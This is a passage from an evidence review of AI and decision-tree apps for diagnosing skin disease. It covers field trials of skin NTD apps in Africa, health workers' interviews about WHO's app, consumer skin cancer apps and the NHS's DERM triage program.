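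### A decision tree without image AI

In 2018 and 2019, Mwageni and colleagues tested the NLR SkinApp, a decision tree that health workers use with signs and symptoms alone. Tanzania accounted for 83% of the patients, although the study is often associated with Ethiopia. After half a day's training, two health workers saw each patient separately using the app, and two skin specialists then examined the patient on the same day.

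The health workers got 44.5% of diagnoses right, as reported earlier. That figure counts the diagnoses people settled on after using the app, while the Kenyan 80% counts the program's own answers, so comparing them doesn't show that photographs work better than questions. A program's accuracy can be very different from that of the people using it. In the experiments in the last section, primary care doctors were right for 22% of photographs when using a program that was right for 47%.

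Pairs of health workers who saw the same patient with the same app agreed only 58% of the time, while the specialists agreed 96% of the time. The app used a decision tree, which always gives the same result for the same answers, so the workers must often have seen or entered different signs, or overruled the app. A classifier removes some of this variation because it analyses the photo directly. Some would remain, since two workers may photograph different patches of skin, and the WHO app has given different results for similar lesions on one patient.

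Mwageni and colleagues also did something that most of these studies omit. Four doctors judged how much harm each piece of wrong advice could do. Of 884 recommendations from the health workers:

| Recommendation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 398 | 45% |
| Wrong diagnosis, no likely harm | 296 | 33% |
| Wrong diagnosis, possible harm | 180 | 20% |
| Wrong diagnosis, possible severe harm | 10 | 1% |

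More than half of the diagnoses were wrong, but only about a fifth of the recommendations could have hurt the patient. The doctors counted a referral as harmless, which ignores the patient's fare and lost work. In one of the severe cases, a health worker advised scabies treatment for a patient with a leprosy reaction, which can destroy nerves. In another, the patient had systemic sclerosis, a disease that hardens the skin and can damage internal organs, and the advice included neither treatment nor a referral. No patient was harmed by this advice, because the specialists decided the treatment.

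This study cannot show whether the app helped, because the workers never diagnosed patients without it. They might have scored 30% alone, or 50%. Mwageni and colleagues say that the next study should compare workers with and without the app. They also cite an earlier test in Nigeria of the paper decision tree on which the app was based, where 82% of diagnoses were correct. The diseases in Nigeria were different, but the gap suggests that a method that works may stop working well when it is moved to a phone.

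### Clinics with and without an app

The eSkinHealth pilot in Côte d'Ivoire did have a comparison group. The pilot used remote dermatologists and no image AI, but its results show where a classifier might help. Yotsu and colleagues matched similar health centres in one rural district. Each group had four nurses and eight community health workers, all trained in skin disease. The centres with the app reported 79 cases of skin NTDs, and the others reported 17.

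The dermatologists found many of the extra cases:

| Disease | App: found by nurses | App: added by dermatologists | No app: all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scabies | 27 | 7 | 6 |
| Buruli ulcer | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| Leprosy | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Lymphatic filariasis | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Yaws | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Mycetoma | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 49 | 30 | 17 |

Nurses with the app reported almost three times as many cases as the other centres, even without the cases the dermatologists added. Record-keeping probably explains some of the difference. The centres without the app registered more skin patients, 311 against 207, but wrote only "dermatosis" for 100 of them, and some of those patients may well have had scabies or leprosy. Staff there also took photographs but did not label them properly, so nobody could check. The patients also differed in age, averaging 32 at the centres with the app and 20 at the others.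 With only four centres in each group, a scabies outbreak in one village could explain much of the gap in scabies cases.

The most useful finding for anyone considering a classifier is that the nurses, even with training and an app that prompted them for the history, recognised only four of the 11 patients with leprosy and half of those with Buruli ulcer. The dermatologists diagnosed the rest, but the median time from registration to remote diagnosis was 21 days, partly because photographs often failed to upload over weak connections. Dermatologists diagnosed about a quarter of the patients in person during monthly visits, which few health services could afford to keep up.

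A classifier that worked offline could give the nurse a suggestion while the patient was still in the room, but it is unclear whether it would have caught the seven missed leprosy patients. In one experiment, a network that members of the same team had trained on West African photographs misclassified most leprosy as scabies. An immediate wrong suggestion could be worse than a delayed correct diagnosis if it led the nurse not to consult the dermatologist. The safest arrangement to test first would give the nurse an immediate suggestion and still send every case to the dermatologist.

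Another eSkinHealth study, described in a registry record that MedPath reproduces, will compare how the app performs in rural and urban parts of Côte d'Ivoire. This should show whether the app suits both settings, but it can't replace a comparison of clinics with and without the app.

### The SkincAIr trial

SkincAIr, the project building a public collection of skin NTD images, has registered the largest field test so far of health workers using a skin classifier (NCT07506967). The European Union funds the project, according to CORDIS, the EU's research database, and the Kenya Medical Research Institute sponsors the trial, according to the SkincAIr consortium (2026).

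Syfrah reproduces the registry record. Dermatologists in the project's five African countries will first collect more than 3,500 images of skin NTDs to train the classifier. The test will involve 50 health workers and about 750 patients in each of Kenya, Ethiopia and Senegal. The workers will diagnose patients without the app for 12 months, with it for six months, and then without it for another six. A dermatologist at the same site will examine every patient independently, which makes the reference diagnosis considerably better than the one used in Kenya in 2024.

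The main measure is how much the workers' accuracy improves with the app. The investigators require an improvement of at least 15%, but it is unclear from the record whether this means 15 percentage points or a 15% relative gain. If workers start at 45% accuracy, as in the NLR SkinApp study, they would need to reach 60% under the first reading and about 52% under the second. The investigators should specify which they mean before they see any results. They expect to finish collecting data for the main measure in February 2029.

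The study is not randomised, and everyone will know when the app is on. The same workers take part in all three periods and each is compared with himself or herself, so a group of unusually good workers can't make the app look effective. But anything else that changes over the two years could be mistaken for an effect of the app. Workers may improve because they spend a year recording skin cases alongside a dermatologist, the disease mix may shift, or weak staff may leave.

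The third period helps to separate some of these explanations. The table gives three invented results:

| Without the app | With the app | After withdrawal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 60% | 45% | The app helps while workers use it and teaches them little |
| 45% | 60% | 60% | Workers learned from the app, or would have improved anyway |
| 45% | 50% | 55% | Workers are improving steadily, perhaps for other reasons |

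If accuracy rises when workers get the app and falls when they lose it, that would be fairly good evidence that the app works, since few other causes would appear and disappear on the same dates. The investigators hope that workers will keep their new skill after losing the app, but that result would be the hardest to attribute to it. The 12 months before the app arrives offer a partial check. If accuracy is flat throughout and then jumps in the month the app arrives, the app is the obvious cause, but if accuracy was already climbing, the later gain may just continue that trend. A full year without the app also lets the investigators compare the same calendar months with and without it, which matters if some skin diseases are seasonal.

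Giving each clinic a random start date would have solved most of this at little extra cost. Every clinic would still have received the app, but chance would have decided which clinics had it in any given month and which were still waiting.

The sample is large enough for the main measure but small for particular diseases. If patients arrive evenly, the three countries together will contribute about 1,100 patients before the app and 560 with it. That would be enough to estimate the change in accuracy to within roughly five percentage points, or somewhat more because patients of the same worker tend to have similar results. However, each worker would see only about four study patients during the six months with the app, which is not much practice. If 6% of patients have a skin NTD, the period with the app would include about 34 of them, spread over 11 kinds of disease. The trial probably needs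 more, and could find them by recruiting in areas where these diseases are common.

### Whether patients got better

No published field test of image-reading software in clinics with few dermatologists appears to have measured whether patients healed, avoided disability or started the right treatment sooner. The Kenyan and Brazilian tests compared the app's output with specialists' diagnoses. The eSkinHealth pilot recorded how long a remote diagnosis took but not when treatment began, and its nurses entered a follow-up visit for only 38 of 207 patients.

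Research in richer countries is not far ahead. In *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics*, Ocker-Serger, Livingstone and colleagues (2026) reviewed work on skin cancer from 2015 to 2025. They excluded 389 publications that reported only technical performance and found 33 studies that went beyond it. Most of those measured effects such as doctors' confidence or speed. Only one observed a change in what happened to patients. With AI advice, doctors in that study cut out 84 of 190 harmless moles instead of 104, and still caught every melanoma. *Teledermatology*, a 2026 review of eight articles on mobile apps, likewise found limited evidence of long-term clinical benefit.

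SkincAIr may be the first field test to come close to measuring how soon patients are treated. Its secondary measures include the time from a patient's first contact with health care to a confirmed diagnosis. This doesn't include the wait for treatment, but it is much closer to what matters for a patient with leprosy than the percentage of correct answers.

Disability itself would be very hard to study this way. If 40% of new leprosy patients had a visible disability at diagnosis, as in Shandong, and an app could lower this to 30%, a trial would need about 360 leprosy patients in each group, by standard calculations, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. In the NLR SkinApp study, 12 of 443 patients had leprosy. At that rate, the trial would have to enrol more than 26,000 skin patients, about 12 times as many as SkincAIr plans.

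Healing of common diseases is far easier to measure. If an app raised the share of patients whose skin had cleared after four weeks from 60% to 75%, a trial would usually need about 150 patients in each group to show it, or a few hundred after allowing for the fact that patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results. The difficulty is finding the patients again. When Yotsu and colleagues asked their nurses why so few follow-up visits were on record, they often said that patients had not come back. Some had presumably healed and others had given up on the clinic, and investigators would have to telephone or visit them to find out which.

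## What health workers and patients report

Field tests measure how often an app is right but show little about what a nurse does with its answer. Interviews from the Kenyan test of WHO's Skin NTDs app provide some evidence on this. In November 2024, 36 health workers who had used the app for five or six months came to a second workshop. Quilter and colleagues held four group discussions with them and interviewed 15 individually, for 30 to 45 minutes each.

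Interviews like these show how people use a tool and can uncover failures nobody thought to measure, but they can't show whether the diagnoses were right. The Kenyan workers also had more help than most users would get, since the project trained them, paid for their mobile data and answered technical questions over WhatsApp. Fourteen of the 36 worked at the highest-level facilities in the study, and only seven at small community clinics. Another 11 workers started using the app but did not come back to discuss it, and they may have liked it less.

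### Fewer referrals and more confidence

The workers said that before they had the app, they sent most skin patients to a specialist, often without examining them properly, which they called "clearing and referring". They did this partly because they were busy, and one clinical officer's hospital saw up to 150 patients a day. The specialist clinics ran once a week or once a month, and some patients never reached them. Workers who referred every rash also got no practice in treating one, so they kept referring.

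With the app, many workers began to examine and treat these patients themselves. Some became the local expert, and one said that colleagues called for help with skin patients even on days off. The workers believed that patients were getting treatment earlier, spending less on travel and dropping out of care less often. Workers in small clinics used to send photographs to dermatologists over WhatsApp and sometimes got no reply, but the app gave a result at once.

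The workers also thought the app reduced stigma. When they were unsure of a diagnosis, they used to call two or three colleagues into the room to look at the patient, who felt exposed and could see that nobody knew the answer. With the app, they could stay alone with the patient, which gave the patient more privacy. But they also lost the help of colleagues, who, unlike the app, can feel a lump or ask a question that nobody else has thought of.

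Nobody counted referrals before and after workers started using the app, so the size of the change is unknown. Workers probably know whether they have stopped referring almost everyone, though, so their reports of making fewer referrals are believable.

### Whether the confidence was deserved

Many workers felt most confident when the app suggested the disease they already had in mind. This agreement is evidence for the diagnosis, but it may be weaker than it feels because the worker and the app can make the same mistakes. Suppose a worker correctly diagnoses 50 of 100 patients and the app's first answer is correct for 70. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are correct for 35 patients and both are wrong for 15. If they choose the same wrong disease for five of those 15, they agree on 40 patients and are correct for 35 of them, or 88%. But if both tend to mistake ringworm for eczema, they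 might agree on 55 patients and be correct for only 40 of them, or 73%.

Either figure is well above the worker's own 50%. However, the app lists several diseases, so a worker who searches the whole list for their own diagnosis will often find it. If the list always included that diagnosis, finding it there would add no information, and the worker would still be right half the time.

Some of the new confidence may also have little to do with image AI. Yotsu and colleagues heard very similar accounts in Côte d'Ivoire, where the eSkinHealth app connected health workers to dermatologists but did not analyse photographs. One community health worker said that people now came to him because he had a tablet, and that showing them their own photographs won their trust. A nurse in the comparison group, who had the training but not the app, said, "now in my village, I'm known as a dermatologist." Training,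 equipment and outside attention can evidently raise a worker's confidence and standing without image AI. The Kenyan project provided all of these alongside the app and had no comparison group, so their effects can't be separated.

Quilter and colleagues also caution that workers may have been polite about the app because some of the research team had helped to develop it, and that enthusiasm for a new tool can fade.

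Published success stories are even weaker evidence. WHO Foundation's *The Health Workers Using AI to Diagnose Skin Disease* is a promotional account of two Kenyan users. One of them, a clinical officer called Ben, was focusing on the sores on a child's legs until the app's list prompted him to ask about other symptoms. He then found sores on the arms too and diagnosed scabies. The story shows how a suggestion can help by giving the worker a reason to examine the patient again. But a promotional account is unlikely to include cases where the list misled the worker, so such stories can't show how often the app helps.

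### When the app failed

Workers at some rural clinics could not use the image classifiers when the network was down. One nurse dealt with a weak signal by finding a spot where photographs uploaded faster. Sall and colleagues point out that workers can store a photograph and upload it later, but by then the patient may have gone home.

This failure looks fixable. In a 2025 interview with the WHO Foundation, WHO's José Antonio Ruiz-Postigo said that trials of an offline version had worked and that the team needed money to develop it. SkincAIr's app already works offline and uploads its data when the phone reconnects, according to HSLU (2026), a Swiss university working on the project.

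The app repeatedly displayed the message "not human skin" when workers photographed patients. One clinician tried more light and different positions, but the app still rejected the picture. A public health officer feared that the patient watching him would think he did not know what he was doing. He also thought the message stigmatised patients. An accuracy test would not have revealed this harm, because it happens before the app makes a diagnosis.

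Some workers thought the app was failing to recognise dark skin. This is plausible because the app was trained with 50,000 pictures that don't show skin, and a program trained to reject such pictures may also reject kinds of skin that were rare in its training data. The developers' figure of 70% dark skin is ambiguous and doesn't rule this out. But poor light, blur or a badly ulcerated sore could also make a photograph look unlike skin. The workers could not easily tell these causes apart, since they would have had few light-skinned patients for comparison. Testers could check whether skin colour matters by photographing healthy skin of many colours with the same phone in the same light, then counting the rejections for each colour.

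Carrion and colleagues do not report how many photographs the app rejected, so their accuracy figures of 78% and 80% may overstate how often it gave a useful answer.

Workers also complained that the app gave a diagnosis without a treatment, so some searched Google for one. The app does include WHO's treatment advice, but in a separate section. Quilter and colleagues suggest putting the advice directly after the diagnosis. This would save time when the diagnosis is right, but would also make it easier to treat a wrong diagnosis without questioning it. The advice could start with the checks a worker should make before treating.

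Only one of the health workers had heard of the WHO training manual that all of the app's educational content comes from, which is one point in favour of putting guidance on a phone.

### Knowing enough to doubt the app

Most of the workers described the app as a second opinion. They compared its list with the patient's history and their own examination, and when they disagreed with it they asked a colleague or referred the patient. A minority treated its answer as certain, including one who said "100% this is the skin condition". Quilter and colleagues think this may be automation bias. They don't say how many workers did this, and the interviews may understate the number because workers may not admit to a research team that they misuse its app.

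Carme Carrion, who led the Kenyan assessment, told WHO Foundation that the app is for building workers' skills and is "not meant as a diagnostic tool". Workers still used it to reach a diagnosis when seeing patients. A stated purpose does little to protect patients if the app shows a list of diseases and the worker has no other guidance.

Quilter and colleagues note that WHO made the app for people who know little dermatology, but using it safely requires enough dermatology to recognise when it is wrong. Referring patients whenever the worker disagrees with the app is a sensible rule, but a worker who has no diagnosis in mind can't disagree, so the rule protects patients least when their health worker knows little dermatology.

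Two of the Kenyan stories show how hard it is to doubt the app well. One clinical officer photographed a patient and the app suggested yaws. Yaws was not common in the region, so the officer became suspicious and asked more questions. Carrion told WHO Foundation about a doctor who dismissed a suggestion of leprosy, because nobody had seen leprosy in the area for hundreds of years. When the app suggested leprosy for another patient, the doctor went back to his old books and decided it was right. Both used the same argument, that the disease does not occur here. It was probably sound for yaws, which is not among the skin NTDs that Quilter and colleagues list for Kenya, but it nearly cost a patient the right diagnosis of leprosy. (The interview mentions no laboratory test, so the leprosy itself is not certain.)

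To reduce the risk, Quilter and colleagues propose reminders that the app is only an aid, regular training, and clearer explanations of its answers. They also hope the app's low, medium and high confidence labels will encourage workers to question it. In the Spanish experiment by Medela and colleagues, though, the displayed confidence made little difference to clinicians.

The paradox may be less severe than it sounds, because a worker can sometimes tell that a diagnosis is wrong without knowing the right one, using a simple check such as testing a patch for loss of feeling. A short list of such checks is much easier to teach than dermatology. The checks won't catch every mistake, but they can give a worker who has no opinion about the diagnosis a reason to disagree with the app.

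### What happens when referrals fall

If health workers refer fewer patients, dermatologists have fewer chances to correct the app's mistakes. Quilter and colleagues therefore argue that as referrals fall, the app's accuracy becomes more important and missed cases become more serious.

Whether patients lose by this depends on how many of them would have completed the journey. Let $a$ be the share of referred patients who reach the dermatologist, $s$ the share of leprosy patients whom the worker recognises with the app's help, and $r$ the share of unrecognised leprosy patients whom the worker refers anyway. If the dermatologist recognises everyone who arrives, the share of leprosy patients who get the right diagnosis is

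$$s + (1-s)\,r\,a$$

If the clinic refers everyone without using the app, the share is $a$. The table shows how many of 100 people with leprosy are diagnosed, assuming that workers with the app recognise 60 of them. All these figures are invented.

| | 40% complete the journey | 80% complete the journey |
|---|---|---|
| No app, worker refers everyone | 40 | 80 |
| App, worker still refers all unrecognised cases | 76 | 92 |
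| App, worker refers half of them | 68 | 76 |
| App, worker refers none of them | 60 | 60 |

The app helps even if referrals stop entirely in places where most patients never reach a dermatologist, but where most do, it helps only if workers keep referring the patients they are unsure about. Florence, the nurse in the WHO Foundation's account of health workers, works at a dispensary a two-hour walk from the dermatologist, and patients may wait weeks for an appointment. A fall in referrals at her dispensary would probably do less harm than at a large hospital with its own specialist clinic. Nobody has published the share of referred patients who arrive at the Kenyan facilities, so it is unclear which column is more accurate.

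The workers said they were still likely to refer suspected skin NTDs and mostly kept patients with common conditions at the clinic. This is the right division of work, but it only protects patients with a tropical disease if someone suspects it. If the app and the worker both mistake leprosy for ringworm, the worker won't refer the patient.

Quilter and colleagues suggest that the app should favour sensitivity over specificity. This works if a flag leads to a quick check, but if every flag leads to a referral, the extra false alarms would mean that patients again make the needless journeys the app was supposed to prevent.

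### Ratings out of five

Several surveys have asked health workers to rate WHO's app using uMARS, a standard questionnaire. Users rate how engaging, functional, attractive and informative the app is from 1 to 5, and the average is its quality score. A separate score covers how they think the app affects their knowledge and practice.

Carrion and colleagues used it for the AI version in Kenya. Moungui, Iyawa and colleagues (2025), in *Usability and quality evaluation of the World Health Organization SkinNTDs app*, used it in Cameroon for version 3, which has a decision tree and reference pictures but no image AI. They compared their results with a 2024 survey of the same version in Ghana and Kenya.

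| Survey | Image AI | People | Quality | Perceived impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana and Kenya | No | 60 | 4.02 | 4.47 |
| Kenya | Yes | 38 | 3.82 | 4.1 |
| Cameroon | No | 180 | 3.61 | 3.88 |

The AI version did not score higher than the older version had in Ghana and Kenya. The two surveys had different respondents, so this doesn't show that the AI made the app worse, but nothing in the ratings suggests that users found it much better.

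The Cameroonian scores are based on very little use. Of the 180 people, 139 had downloaded the app less than a week earlier, and 79 were student nurses. The effect of training on their ratings is also unclear. People trained to use the app rated its quality at 3.80 and the others at 3.51, but after Moungui and colleagues adjusted for other factors, the trained group's ratings were slightly lower.

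The comments are more useful than the scores. People in Cameroon wanted more pictures of dark skin, versions in Hausa and Fulani, and an app that takes up less space on a phone. Some had no reliable electricity to charge a phone. About 43% had no internet on their phones most of the time, so many of them would be unable to use the current AI version. Some feared that relying on the app would weaken their diagnostic skills. They would recommend the app (3.96 out of 5) but not pay for it (1.82), so a ministry that wants health workers to use such a tool should expect to cover the cost.

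Ratings like these cannot replace a test of accuracy, because a worker who never learns that a diagnosis was wrong has no reason to rate the app lower for it.

### What patients think

Quilter and colleagues relied on health workers' accounts of how patients reacted and did not interview patients themselves. The health workers said that many patients were pleased to watch the app being used, and that some went home and told their neighbours to come. Others were doubtful, including one who had already seen several dermatologists without getting better and did not see why another photograph would help.

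Health workers disagree about whether patients should see the screen. In Kenya, a clinical officer sat so that the patient could follow each step, and thought this built confidence. In Cameroon, some workers feared that patients would trust them less if they consulted a phone, and recommended using it discreetly. Patients who see the screen may also read incorrect suggestions, a risk the Kenyan workers did not raise. The classifier for skin NTDs always fills its list of suggested diseases, so a patient with eczema may see leprosy on it.

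No published study appears to have systematically asked patients in clinics with few dermatologists about an app that reads photos of skin. The patients in the WHO Foundation's promotional account praise the app, but the Foundation chose whom to feature. One of them, Salome, is also a volunteer health worker and believes the app would help her persuade families in remote villages to seek treatment.

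Studies of related tools give some idea of what patients might say. *Acceptability of artificial intelligence for cervical cancer screening in Dschang, Cameroon* found that most women expected AI to make health workers' diagnoses more precise. A few, especially the more educated, worried that the phone or the AI would make mistakes, or that the person using it would lack experience. *mHealth Monitoring of Treatment of Cutaneous Leishmaniasis Patients* found that patients in Colombia accepted an app that community health workers used to follow their treatment. The app saved them long and costly journeys, but it monitored a known disease, so they did not have to trust it for a diagnosis.

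Patients in better-served countries want a doctor to stay in charge. In *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology Among Saudi Adults*, people agreed strongly that AI should work under medical supervision (4.27 out of 5) and that the doctor's view should prevail in a disagreement (4.11). Their trust in AI for skin diagnosis was lower, at 3.26. Atak and Karadeniz (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence in acne vulgaris patients* that 67.5% of 123 patients in Türkiye wanted a professional to confirm the AI's advice. A patient in a rural clinic may want the same, but the only professional there may be a nurse who is relying on the AI.

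Better evidence may come from Senegal, where Sall and colleagues plan to interview 40 to 50 community members with and without a skin NTD. They also plan to include people from communities affected by leprosy. Until 2023, Senegal had a law that set up nine villages to isolate leprosy patients. People who have lived with that policy may have strong views on who should photograph their skin and who else should be in the room when the result appears.

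## Products in routine use and the rules that govern them

The Kenyan health workers used WHO's app in a research project, but other skin programs are already in routine use, either as apps anyone can download or as part of a hospital's referral system. The evidence on them is mostly about skin cancer in rich countries, so a rural clinic can't use it to judge how well a program would recognise scabies or leprosy. It does show how much accuracy varies between similar products, and which safeguards a health service uses when it lets a program make some decisions alone.

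### Ten apps for the public

Murad Alam of Northwestern University and colleagues ran each of ten consumer apps on two photographs from each of 193 patients whose skin growths had a confirmed diagnosis. They published the test in *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 1 December 2026. All ten apps were available in April 2026, according to the Russian news report *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи* (Гоменюк, 2026).

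| | Worst app | Best app |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for cancers and precancers | 42.2% | 96.4% |
| Specificity | 0% | 80% |
| Sensitivity for melanoma | 0% | 100% |

Two apps reached a sensitivity of 90% or more, and another reached a specificity of about 80%, but no app did both. ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) reports that one app missed all 20 melanomas diagnosed by biopsy.

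Two other apps caught every melanoma, but their specificity was no higher than 15%, so they flagged at least 85 of every 100 harmless growths. If one growth in 100 were a melanoma, a flag from such an app would raise the chance of melanoma from 1% to about 1.2%. A negative result would be more useful, but few users would get one. Twenty melanomas are too few to prove perfect sensitivity, because an app that misses one in eight would still catch all 20 about 7% of the time.

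All of these patients had a growth that doctors had assessed. Ordinary users probably photograph more spots that are obviously harmless, so specificity may be somewhat better at home. Better specificity would not reduce the number of melanomas the app misses.

Earlier tests were also discouraging. Fierce Healthcare's *Consumer smartphone apps not accurate for melanoma detection* reports that three of the four apps in one test called at least 30% of melanomas "unconcerning". Physics World's *Smartphone apps fall short on skin cancer diagnosis* covers a 2020 review in which SkinVision, the app with the best results, had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78%. Those figures came from only 252 growths, and the reviewers expected the app to do worse in ordinary use.

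Users can't easily tell the best of these apps from the worst. The app that missed every melanoma was available alongside the others, and someone it falsely reassured would have had no reason to doubt it. A health worker should therefore give an app's answer no weight unless they can name a published test of that app on patients like their own.

### ModelDerm's 1.69 million requests

ModelDerm, the free web program that did poorly on Stanford's photographs of dark skin, has an unusually large record of public use. In *Planet-wide performance of a skin disease AI algorithm validated in Korea*, Han, Cho and colleagues analysed 1,691,032 requests from 228 countries. Europe accounted for 47.9% of the requests and Africa for 2.9% (about 49,000).

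Nobody knows what most of these users had, so the requests alone can't show how often ModelDerm was right. Han and colleagues estimated its sensitivity and specificity from separate sources. For sensitivity, they used photographs from Korean hospitals, where doctors had diagnosed the patients. ModelDerm listed a cancer among its top three suggestions for 78.2% of the photographs that showed one.

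For specificity, they used requests that Korean users had sent to the website. The program listed a cancer in 12.0% of them. Han and colleagues counted every one of these as a false alarm, which gave a specificity of 88.0%. This sounds harsh, but it makes little difference when cancer is rare. Let $f$ be the share of requests flagged, $s$ the sensitivity and $\pi$ the share of requests that really show cancer. The true specificity is then

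$$1-\frac{f-s\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If 1% of the requests showed cancer and the program caught 78.2% of them, the specificity would be 88.7%, less than a point higher.

Specificity was 93.0% on the hospital photographs alone, so the false-alarm rate was 7% on that curated collection. It was up to 12% on the pictures people send, which include blurred photographs and conditions that the collection left out. Any developer with a busy website could make this check without diagnosing any users.

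The sensitivity figure, 78.2%, has no such correction. It comes from hospital photographs, and the program may well miss more cancers in pictures people take at home. Han and colleagues treat it as a maximum. If both figures held, 1,000 requests that included ten cancers would produce about eight correct flags, two missed cancers and 119 false alarms.

ModelDerm also covers harmless and infectious diseases, and these results matter more to a rural clinic. On the Korean hospital photographs, its top three suggestions included the right disease in 62.5% of body ringworm cases, 42.6% of impetigo cases and 20.8% of cases of tinea versicolor, a common fungal infection that leaves pale or dark patches.

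Han and colleagues suggest that such programs could help track skin disease around the world. The program suggested infections for 17.1% of requests from Africa, a higher share than for any other continent, which fits the village surveys. But the program often misses impetigo, and its users are only people who own a phone and chose to try it, so a ministry would learn more from examining a few hundred villagers.

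### A program that discharges patients in England

England uses skin AI in a much more controlled way. General practitioners refer patients with a suspicious growth to a hospital, where DERM, a program made by the London company Skin Analytics, helps decide who needs to see a dermatologist. In October 2026 the company announced that all 18 hospital trusts in the South East would use it for three years, starting that autumn. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reports that 25 trusts elsewhere in England already use DERM and that, by the company's count, it has assessed more than 250,000 patients.

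NICE, which advises England's National Health Service on new treatments, describes how DERM works in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). Trained staff photograph the growth using a smartphone with a dermoscopic lens and upload the picture. DERM assigns it to one of seven types: three kinds of cancer, three conditions that can precede cancer or resemble it, and harmless growths. If the picture fits more than one type, DERM assigns the most serious. The hospital can discharge a patient from the urgent cancer queue if DERM classifies the growth as harmless, and a dermatologist reviews the other cases.

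The program excludes patients under 18, growths covered by hair, and growths on the palms, soles, nails and moist surfaces such as the mouth. About a quarter of the growths that general practitioners refer urgently are ineligible. These exclusions protect patients in England, where someone with a dark spot on the sole goes straight to a dermatologist. In an African clinic, they rule out the parts of the body where melanoma is most likely, and there may be no dermatologist to send the patient to.

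### How many cancers it misses

The table compares DERM with dermatologists in three studies. The dermatologists judged photographs in the first study and saw patients in person in the other two. The first two studies are company trials that NICE reviewed. The third, *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), is by doctors at a hospital trust in the Manchester area.

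| Study | Sensitivity: DERM | Sensitivity: dermatologists | Specificity: DERM | Specificity: dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-005 | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| DERM-003 | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |
| Manchester, biopsied growths | 95.3% | 88.5% | 21% | 61% |

DERM's sensitivity hardly changes between studies, but its specificity ranges from 21% to 73%. Much of that range comes from which harmless growths each study counted. The Manchester figures cover only growths that a dermatologist had chosen to remove or biopsy, so they leave out those that were easy to recognise as harmless. The dermatologists' sensitivity of 88.5% also understates their safety, because they sent all of those cancers for biopsy, even when cancer was not their first guess.

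NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM is less sensitive than dermatologists, but that doesn't show that it is as sensitive. In DERM-005, DERM's true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 85% to 98%, and neither of the company's trials tested whether DERM and dermatologists were equivalent.

The company's monitoring data give a sensitivity of about 98%, and it says DERM rules out cancer correctly 99.5% of the time. The second figure needs some context. Only 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, so a program that cleared everybody would be right for 94% of them. In its economic model, the company assumed a specificity of 42%. For 10,000 eligible patients, of whom 600 have cancer, these figures give:

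| | Sensitivity 98% | Sensitivity 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless growths cleared | 3,948 | 3,948 |
| Cancers cleared by mistake | 12 | 30 |
| Cleared patients without cancer | 99.7% | 99.2% |

If DERM detects 95% of cancers rather than 98%, it would send home more than twice as many people with cancer. Either way, it would remove about 40% of patients from the urgent queue, which is the reason for using it. In 2023/24, 120,000 people on that queue waited longer than the 28-day standard for an answer.

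Earnshaw and colleagues could check some of DERM's mistakes because a dermatologist at their hospital still reviewed every patient whom DERM marked for discharge. They followed the first 1,230 growths that DERM assessed there, starting in November 2024. Reviewers looked at 519 of them, including 208 whose pictures were unsuitable for DERM. Those 208 were 17% of all the growths, even though the hospital had its own photography service. DERM had given an answer for the other 311, of which reviewers discharged 231 and called 80 in to see a dermatologist. Four of those 80 had cancers that DERM had classed as harmless: three basal cell carcinomas, which seldom spread, and one squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread.

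Four missed cancers in 311 is about one in 78. The company's 99.5% figure implies one in 200, but four cases are too few to rule that rate out. Finding the four through the human check took 80 appointments and 35 biopsies, or 20 appointments per cancer. In a trust with long queues, those appointments could delay other patients' diagnoses. Earnshaw and colleagues still think it may be too early to remove the check.

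DERM named the exact disease in only 28.6% of 318 biopsied growths, compared with 61.6% for dermatologists, partly because its rule is to choose the most serious type. A dermatologist who reads "melanoma" on the screen may be swayed by it, so the researchers suggest showing only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign". Similarly, showing a rural nurse "refer", "test for feeling" or "treat here" may be safer than showing the name of a disease.

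### What happens to the people it clears

Patients discharged without a biopsy have no confirmed diagnosis, so the company has looked for missed cancers mainly by checking whether these patients come back. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, the company's 2023 account of DERM's use at two hospital trusts, reported that no patient discharged by DERM had returned with cancer in the same growth.

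This is encouraging, but a missed melanoma can take years to be discovered, and by then some patients will have moved or died of something else. In a commentary with the same title, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) raised concerns about possible bias. The company's team replied in *Response*, accepting part of the criticism about patients with missing outcomes but denying that it undermined the results. The team had final diagnoses for 8,500 growths from 14,500 patients.

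According to the reply, the company also compares DERM's sensitivity every quarter with fixed targets of 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma and 90% for the other types. Setting targets in advance is good practice because it stops a company from deciding afterwards that a poor result was acceptable.

There is much less evidence for dark skin. One of the company's two trials had no Black participants, and in the other they made up 1%. The company's later data show no missed cancers in people with skin types V and VI. But fewer than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses in the UK are in Black and Asian people, so this result must be based on a small number of cancers. If there were only five, a program that misses 45% of cancers would still have a 5% chance of detecting all five. NICE therefore requires a health professional to review every patient with black or brown skin. It reviewed the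 guidance in March 2026 and kept its recommendations.

NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* says that hospitals should get informed consent and consider a second reading of all cases when they first introduce DERM. NICE first recommended only more research, but then approved three years of use while the company collects evidence. It can withdraw its approval if the company does not provide that evidence.

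In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced DERM Zero, a version certified for use with an ordinary smartphone. It could help clinics that cannot afford dermoscopic lenses, but all the studies above used pictures taken through such a lens. Ordinary photographs show less detail, so clinics should not assume that DERM Zero will also reach a sensitivity of 95%.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

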